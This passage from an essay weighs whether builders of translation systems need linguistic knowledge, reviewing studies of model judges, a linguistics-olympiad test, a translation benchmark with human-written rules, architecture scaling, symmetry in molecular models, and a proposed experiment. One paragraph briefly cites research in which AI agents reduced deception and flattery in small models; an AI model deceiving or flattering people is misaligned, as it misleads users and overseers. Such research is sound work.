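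Language models that judge translations are now also used inside the systems they might judge. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, describe an entry that generates several translations of each passage and uses language models to choose one by comparing them in pairs. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) had already warned that an automatic ranking may favour systems that use automatic measures to select their output. For the following year, WMT (2026) planned to have people compare the submitted systems' translations directly, and not to exclude systems solely because of low automatic scores.

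WMT also planned to rely less on people for other work. It announced that any reference translations would be machine output that people had edited or a program had selected. In its call for test suites from outside researchers, WMT said that language models could write and grade them.

### What general models know about linguistics

That last change points to a serious objection. Everything so far supports the need for knowledge of language, but a general model's training text includes grammars too. If the model can list the ways German marks negation, an engineer can use it to fill in the CheckList grid.

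Current models can also do linguistic analysis that nobody has done for them. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) tested models on the then unpublished 2026 problems of the International Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. A typical problem gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with translations, and the solver has to work out the rules, explain them and translate new sentences. The five languages included Komnzo, from New Guinea, and Iquito, from Peru.

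Members of the official jury graded the models' answers much as they grade students' answers. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5, which would have placed it fourth and above the lowest gold-medal score of 70.0. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver. An ensemble that took the best answers of four mid-sized open models scored only 20.3.

Claude's success on the problems doesn't seem to come from remembering the languages. Removing the languages' names and background lowered its automatic score from 60.1 to 57.2, well within the margin of error. Claude also did worse than Kimi K2.6, an open model, on multiple-choice questions about the five languages (68.7 against 83.2 per cent), but far better on the problems.

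The jury did find weaknesses in the models' explanations. Students tended to build one compact account of all the data, while models reasoned from one task to the next and sometimes contradicted themselves. In some tasks, Gemini gave a wrong theory of colour words in Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea, but it gave the right one in a task that asked how such words are formed. The organisers had asked for a separate explanation of each task, which must have encouraged this. But no model isolated "-a-", a Komnzo verb element that appears in sentences about the less recent past, and the jury said that students sometimes catch broad patterns like this.

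A gold medal at a school linguistics olympiad doesn't make someone a professional linguist, but it does show more skill in grammatical analysis than most language engineers need. Olympiad problems are easier than a developer's, though, in that the setters have already defined the question and chosen data that contain the answer. A developer with a bad translation in a language nobody on the team reads starts without a defined question or data known to contain the answer.

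### How far model judges agree with people

How well models agree with human judges depends heavily on what they are judging. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* compared four models with professional annotators who had marked errors using the MQM method. The table gives the F1 agreement on where the errors are, from 0 to 1. The last column shows the best of the four models' scores in each row, which slightly overstates how well the models agree with the annotators.

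| Errors | Two people | A person and the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Any major error | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Any minor error | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Grammar | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.06 |

Models agreed with people about mistranslation and grammar errors as well as people agreed with each other. They did much worse on small errors, which increasingly distinguish the best systems from one another. The professionals agreed so little about where the grammar was wrong that a model disagreeing with one of them may be right. The models were mid-range or older, and two of the four ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off, so current models may do better.

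Models are better judges when they only rate the translation as a whole. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), ratings from Gemini 3 Flash correlated with those of native speakers at over 0.86 for French and Indonesian and at least 0.73 for Khmer, Javanese and Ukrainian. Ratings from different people using the same method typically correlate at about 0.48, though that figure comes from a different study with different texts.

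Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, similarly found that model judges were the best automatic way to tell which of two systems was better overall, but that simple comparisons with a human reference, such as chrF, were better at judging single passages. Specially written test sets also showed that automatic judges could give high scores to fluent text unrelated to the original.

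### Who can write the rule

In *Last Translation Benchmark*, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on whether models can do the specialist's part. They asked speakers of many languages to submit texts that leading models translate badly, each with a correct translation and one or more rules that a good translation must follow. For example, a Czech translation of "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" has to mark the nurses' gender, and the models used "sestry", which implies women. The rule forbids that word. A model then checks translations against the rule, which is much easier than noticing the problem unprompted.

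The collection has 3,456 examples in 109 languages. Contributors could submit an example only if at least eight of ten models failed it, so low scores are built in and say nothing about ordinary text. The interesting comparison is between three ways of prompting the same models:

| What the model has in its prompt | Share of examples passed | Score from a general model judge |
|---|---|---|
| The text alone | 7.3% | 68.6 |
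| Rules the model wrote beforehand | 13.0% | 69.6 |
| Rules a person wrote | 89.8% | 85.9 |

The models could usually produce the right translation once someone told them what to watch for. They seldom identified this on their own, and a model judge that wasn't given the rules rated the failed translations as fairly good.

The gap between 13.0 and 89.8 per cent overstates the human advantage. Some rules give away the answer, for instance by specifying that "babka" here means a pastry. The contributors also wrote their rules after reading the models' mistakes, while the models wrote theirs before translating anything. A model that had seen the same ten bad translations might have written better rules. Zouhar and colleagues report that reviewers usually rejected contributions written by models because they were too generic or missed the main difficulty, but they give no count. The best translator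 in the comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed about 40 per cent of the examples without help. The comparison did not include GPT-6 Astra or the Claude Fable models.

Human annotators also needed the rules to see what was wrong with the translations, even though they were fluent in both languages. They rated some of the translations twice. Without the rules, they gave the human versions 81.4 and Gemini's 77.0, which is nearly a tie. With the rules, they gave the human versions 90.8 and Gemini's 68.1.

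Little of the missing knowledge was about grammar. Two linguists developed categories for what made the examples hard, and a model then applied them to the whole collection. Syntax and word structure together made up 14 per cent of the labels for level of language, while word meaning made up more than half and what people mean in context made up much of the rest. For example, when a Korean shopkeeper politely called an elderly customer "grandmother", most models treated the two as relatives.

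### Whether AI can design the research

If AI could decide what to build and test, the engineer might not need to know how language works. The closest measured cases come from research on AI safety, not language technology. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents reduce ten measurable faults, such as deception and flattery, in small models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better of two research proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for people. With only 92 pairs, 60 per cent is barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, none did clearly better than chance.

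These results resemble the ones on translation. AI did very well when somebody had already defined the fault and a way to measure it, but poorly when it had to judge what was worth doing. Nobody has yet measured whether the same holds for designing language systems, so extending the result to them is a guess.

### The knowledge or the person

The need is mainly for the knowledge itself. Once somebody had written down that German negates with "kein", or that these nurses are men, a program, a model or an annotator could apply that knowledge. On this evidence, a company doesn't need a linguist to run its tests, and a general model can write a good first draft of many of them.

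Language technology still needs people to notice faults that nobody has described yet, as the contributors to the *Last Translation Benchmark* did. This is true of the models of 2026, but it could change quickly. Most of these people need to be attentive speakers or translators. A linguist's training helps most in the next step, turning one bad sentence into a test that covers every way a language can produce the same fault.

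Part of the job also involves decisions that more knowledge can't settle. Whether a bank's letters to customers in Cairo should be in Egyptian or standard Arabic depends on what the bank and its customers want. A model may predict their answer well, but the prediction is wrong if they disagree with it.

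## How to design a test that could decide the question

Experiments should be able to settle whether people who build language systems need to know how language works. It isn't a matter of choice, like the tone of a bank's letters. But many people in the field hold views on it that no experiment could refute.

### What researchers believed in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the answers of 327 active researchers surveyed a few months before ChatGPT appeared. The researchers said whether they agreed with a series of statements and guessed how many of their colleagues would. The table lists four of the statements in shortened form.

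| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve any important problem in the field | 17% |
| Representations of language structure grounded in linguistic theory will be necessary for some important problems | 50% |
| Strong inductive biases designed by experts will be necessary for some important problems | 51% |
| At least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 will take clear inspiration from linguistics or cognitive science | 61% |

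On average, respondents expected 47 per cent to agree with the statement about scaling, which was 30 points too high and the largest error in the survey. They underestimated support for the other three statements by 12 to 19 points. Researchers who valued linguistic structure were therefore less isolated than they probably thought. At least about a third of respondents must have rejected both of the first two statements, so they thought that scaling would not be enough but that linguistic theory was not what was missing.

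The sample was small, about 5 per cent of those eligible. It had too many Americans and probably too many Twitter users, and opinions may well have changed since.

The wording is a bigger obstacle to settling the question. To refute the claim that linguistic structure will be necessary for "some important" problems, someone would have to solve every important problem without it. Supporters can't prove the claim by pointing to an unsolved problem either, because another method might still work. Only the statement about 2030 has a deadline, and people could still argue about what counts as clear inspiration. Michael and colleagues thought that the most-cited systems of 2022 would not have qualified.

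### Claims that could fail

Specialists can make their claim testable by stating how much the knowledge helps, compared with what, and at what size of model. For example, they could claim that building grammar into a model's design cuts the computation needed for a given quality of translation by a fifth, and that this saving lasts as models grow. They would be wrong if the saving shrank in larger models, or if a structure with no linguistic content saved just as much.

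Rogers's view of training data implies that changing the text a model is trained on should affect it more than changing its design. If the design mattered more, that would be evidence against the view. Linguists could make the narrower claim that their work improves the text. To test this, a funder could choose a language such as Kalamang and spend equal amounts on sentences glossed by a linguist and on plain translations by bilingual speakers. If the plain translations produced an equally good system, the linguists' claim would fail for that language.

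To test whether linguists help define and test the task, several groups could look for faults in the same translation system for the same number of hours. Some groups would include a linguist, some a professional translator, and some would have only a strong general model to help them. Native speakers would then judge each reported fault without knowing who had found it. If the groups with linguists found serious faults that the others missed, that would support hiring linguists. If the groups with only a model did as well as those with linguists, engineers would still need knowledge of how language works but could get it from the model.

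Knowledge in the engineer's head is the hardest to test, because the unit of comparison is a whole team. Suppose a company assigned linguists at random to half of its teams and compared the finished systems. The smallest difference it could reliably detect would be about:

2.8 × s × √(2 ÷ n)

Here s is the usual spread in quality between teams, and n is the number of teams in each half. With ten teams in each half and a spread of 4 points, the company would probably miss any benefit smaller than 5 points. Few companies could afford even a test with twenty teams, so short fault-finding tasks are more realistic.

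### Whether differences in design last

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues have already compared ten general designs for language models at many sizes. For *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), they trained more than 100 models with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters. None of the designs contained a grammar, but one, lightweight convolution, had a built-in assumption that a word depends mostly on nearby words, which is roughly true of language. The table shows the error in predicting text.

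| Size | Plain transformer | Lightweight convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.47 | 2.50 |
| Small | 2.02 | 2.10 |
| Base | 1.75 | 1.95 |
| Large | 1.61 | 1.76 |
| Extra large | 1.49 | 1.75 |

A team that tested only the tiny models would have judged the two designs about equal. The plain transformer improved faster with size than the other nine designs, although some of them beat it on some budgets.

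Predicting text well did not guarantee a useful model either. The largest Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it passes through the layers, had the same text-prediction error as the "large" plain transformer, but it scored 68.0 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, compared with 78.3 for the plain transformer.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much computation changes to language models saved between 2012 and 2023. A tenfold saving means that a new design needs a tenth of the computation to perform as well as the old one. Most of the changes tested saved less than twofold, and the saving did not depend on scale. The main exception was the switch from recurrent networks to transformers, which saved about 8-fold at one level of error and 29-fold at a lower level that takes more computation to reach.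 Extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023, the saving was 352-fold. A better balance between model size and amount of text saved another 3.7-fold, and everything else together saved 2.6-fold.

The figure of 352 is uncertain because the largest models in these experiments had only 29 million parameters. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the estimate extrapolates over about five orders of magnitude. The growth within the tested range is better supported, and it is evidence against the idea that enough computation makes every difference in design disappear. It is also evidence in favour of linguistics, but only if one accepts Henderson's argument that attention captures something about grammar.

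Training text may have mattered more than model design in recent years. Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), while conceding that algorithms had begun to contribute more. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested the claim by combining model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with text collections from the same years. At the largest budget tested, newer text gave a 12.0-fold saving and newer recipes a 3.7-fold saving. The two savings were mostly independent.

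Rogers would predict this result, but it doesn't show that anyone needed linguistics. Much of the improvement in the text came from better filtering, for instance with a program trained to predict which texts would raise a model's scores. Patel and Han also warn that careful selection may matter less for large models, which have capacity to spare. Their test consisted mostly of fairly easy multiple-choice questions in English, so text that improved a model's Turkish would hardly raise its score.

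### Rotation in models of molecules

None of those studies built in a fact known to be exactly true, but this is possible in models that predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. When a molecule turns, its energy stays the same and the forces turn with it. A network that obeys this rule by design is called equivariant. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Sutton's essay with the reply that such symmetries are truths about the world. This should be an easier case for built-in knowledge than grammar, because the rotation rule has no exceptions and many rules of grammar do.

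The results conflict even here. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained an equivariant transformer and an ordinary one to predict how solid objects move and collide. The equivariant one had about half the error at every compute budget, and both errors fell at similar rates as the budget grew. Adding rotated copies of the examples made the ordinary transformer equally data-efficient, provided it went through them thousands of times. But Brehmer and colleagues measured compute in theoretical operations, and two models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time.

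Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of equivariant networks grows with scale. Ten times as much computation cut the error of their unconstrained network by about 28 per cent, and that of their most elaborate equivariant network by about 60 per cent. The pattern also held when they measured training time. However, their four networks differed in more than symmetry, so better evidence comes from one of the equivariant designs, which improved faster when they let it represent directions in finer detail.

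Qu, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs*, found the opposite for a milder kind of help. They gave a network explicit information about angles and distances, and left it to learn rotation from the data. These are the errors of their larger model:

| Training molecules | Energy, with help | Energy, without | Forces, with help | Forces, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
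| 4 million | 1.16 | 1.25 | 6.88 | 7.55 |
| 102 million | 0.67 | 0.64 | 5.10 | 5.23 |

With more data, the help barely improved predictions of forces and slightly worsened predictions of energy. The network without it also ran more than three times as fast. Letting every atom exchange information with every other, however, remained useful at both scales.

Building in a true rule can also take a lot of computation. Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, explain that the computation needed for exact symmetry rises steeply with the detail a network has to represent. Builders therefore leave some detail out, and the network may then be unable to learn certain properties. Their own network learns symmetry from rotated examples and obeys the rule only approximately, but it matched or beat published reference models with less computation.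 On the strict test in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026), networks that learn symmetry this way score near 0 for symmetry, while equivariant networks, which have it built in, mostly score 1. Abbott and colleagues found that the remaining error made little difference to most of the quantities a chemist would measure.

If the advantage from a law of physics can stay constant, grow or vanish depending on the set-up, a single experiment with parses is unlikely to settle much about grammar. These conflicting results are also a reason to use one design, change only the structure being tested, and report running time as well as theoretical computation.

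### What a fair comparison needs

Every version of the model needs the same amount of tuning at every size. Otherwise researchers may credit grammar with gains that came from extra tuning, as probably happened in the AMR dispute, where the baseline was weak. Gundlach and colleagues describe an older training method that most people thought unsuitable for transformers until others found settings that nearly closed the gap. They also found that a set of improvements saved only 7.9-fold when used together, although their separate savings multiplied to 21.7-fold. Researchers should therefore test a structure inside a modern system instead of combining gains measured separately.

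A control with meaningless structure of the same size helps distinguish the effect of grammar from that of extra computation, as the trivial graphs showed. Matching data and computation across the systems being compared keeps any of them from having an uncounted advantage. For a parser that learned from 40,000 hand-parsed sentences, the data includes those sentences and the computation includes the time the parser takes to run.

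The test needs models of several sizes because a model with built-in structure may lead at small sizes and fall behind at larger ones, so results at one size could make a temporary advantage look lasting. The tasks must also leave room for improvement. Brehmer and colleagues wanted tasks with a "low floor and a high ceiling", on which small models would do badly and large ones far better. If every model scores 95, the results can't show whether a structure is useful.

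A result from English alone may depend on English's fairly fixed word order and few word endings. Testing several types of language reduces that risk but increases the number of comparisons. Four languages, four sizes and three tasks give 48, and two or three of them would probably look significant by chance. The researchers should therefore write down beforehand which comparison will decide the question and what each side expects it to show.

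### One experiment in full

A team could test whether parses help a model translate by training transformers to translate into English from German, Turkish, Arabic and Chinese, which build words in very different ways. Each model would learn from one of three versions of the same text. The first is plain, the second has brackets that show the parse, as in "[[the [old dog]] barked]", and the third has brackets that mark a balanced tree that ignores grammar, as in "[[the old] [dog barked]]". If every phrase has two parts, a sentence of n words has n − 1 phrases, so both bracketed versions contain the same number of brackets.

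All models get the same sentence pairs for fine-tuning. The test uses new sentences, chosen in advance to be hard enough that a good plain model still mistranslates many of them. An automatic judge not used in training scores every system. Professional translators then mark errors in the largest systems' translations without knowing which system produced each one. The outcome depends on translation quality rather than a grammar test, because a model trained on parses could do better at grammar without being more useful.

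The main measure is the saving, g:

g = computation the rival needs ÷ computation the parsed version needs

Both amounts are for the same translation quality, and the rival is the better of the other two versions. The table gives four budgets, with about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and two sets of made-up results.

| Operations | Parameters | Tokens | g, if the saving lasts | g, if it fades |
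|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 90 million | 1.8 billion | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 10^19 | 290 million | 5.8 billion | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 10^20 | 910 million | 18 billion | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 10^21 | 2.9 billion | 58 billion | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The specialists' claim about design passes if, at the largest budget, the whole margin of error for g lies above 1.25 in at least three languages and g shows no clear decline across the four budgets. It fails if the whole margin lies below 1.1 in at least three languages. Any other result is inconclusive, and the team would need more runs or a larger model.

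Three runs of each version in each language, plus twelve trial settings at each of the three smaller budgets, would take about 5.6 × 10^22 operations. On a processor that performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second and costs $2 an hour, the computing would cost roughly $80,000, plus the translators' pay. A university group with a good grant could afford it. The team could compare design with data by repeating the experiment with better-selected text and seeing which change saved more.

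The result would still not answer the question for the largest models. Brehmer and colleagues estimate that training the largest language models of 2024 took about 10^25 operations, ten thousand times the largest budget in this test. A steady g over a thousandfold range would make a lasting advantage more likely, but the physics results give reason not to assume one.

### What "necessary" means

No experiment could settle the whole dispute. If "necessary" means that no system could ever work without grammar in its design, Cohere's translator is already a counterexample for many languages. If it means that a team with a certain budget and deadline would do worse without it, experiments can answer the question, but the answer will differ from team to team. Sutton similarly sets no date for the long run, so his defenders would have to name a budget or a year before a test could count against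 his claim.

People also have to agree on what counts as knowledge of language. Henderson and his critics could agree on every measurement of attention and still disagree about whether attention contains any knowledge of language. Likewise, when an engineer asks a model how German marks negation and writes a test from the answer, people may disagree about whether the engineer needed linguistics or only the model.

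Finally, somebody has to decide when a problem is solved. A translation system that gets one sentence in a hundred wrong may be good enough for hotel reviews but useless for drug labels. If adding knowledge of grammar halved those errors, a drug label maker might call that knowledge necessary, even though a hotel would not notice the improvement.
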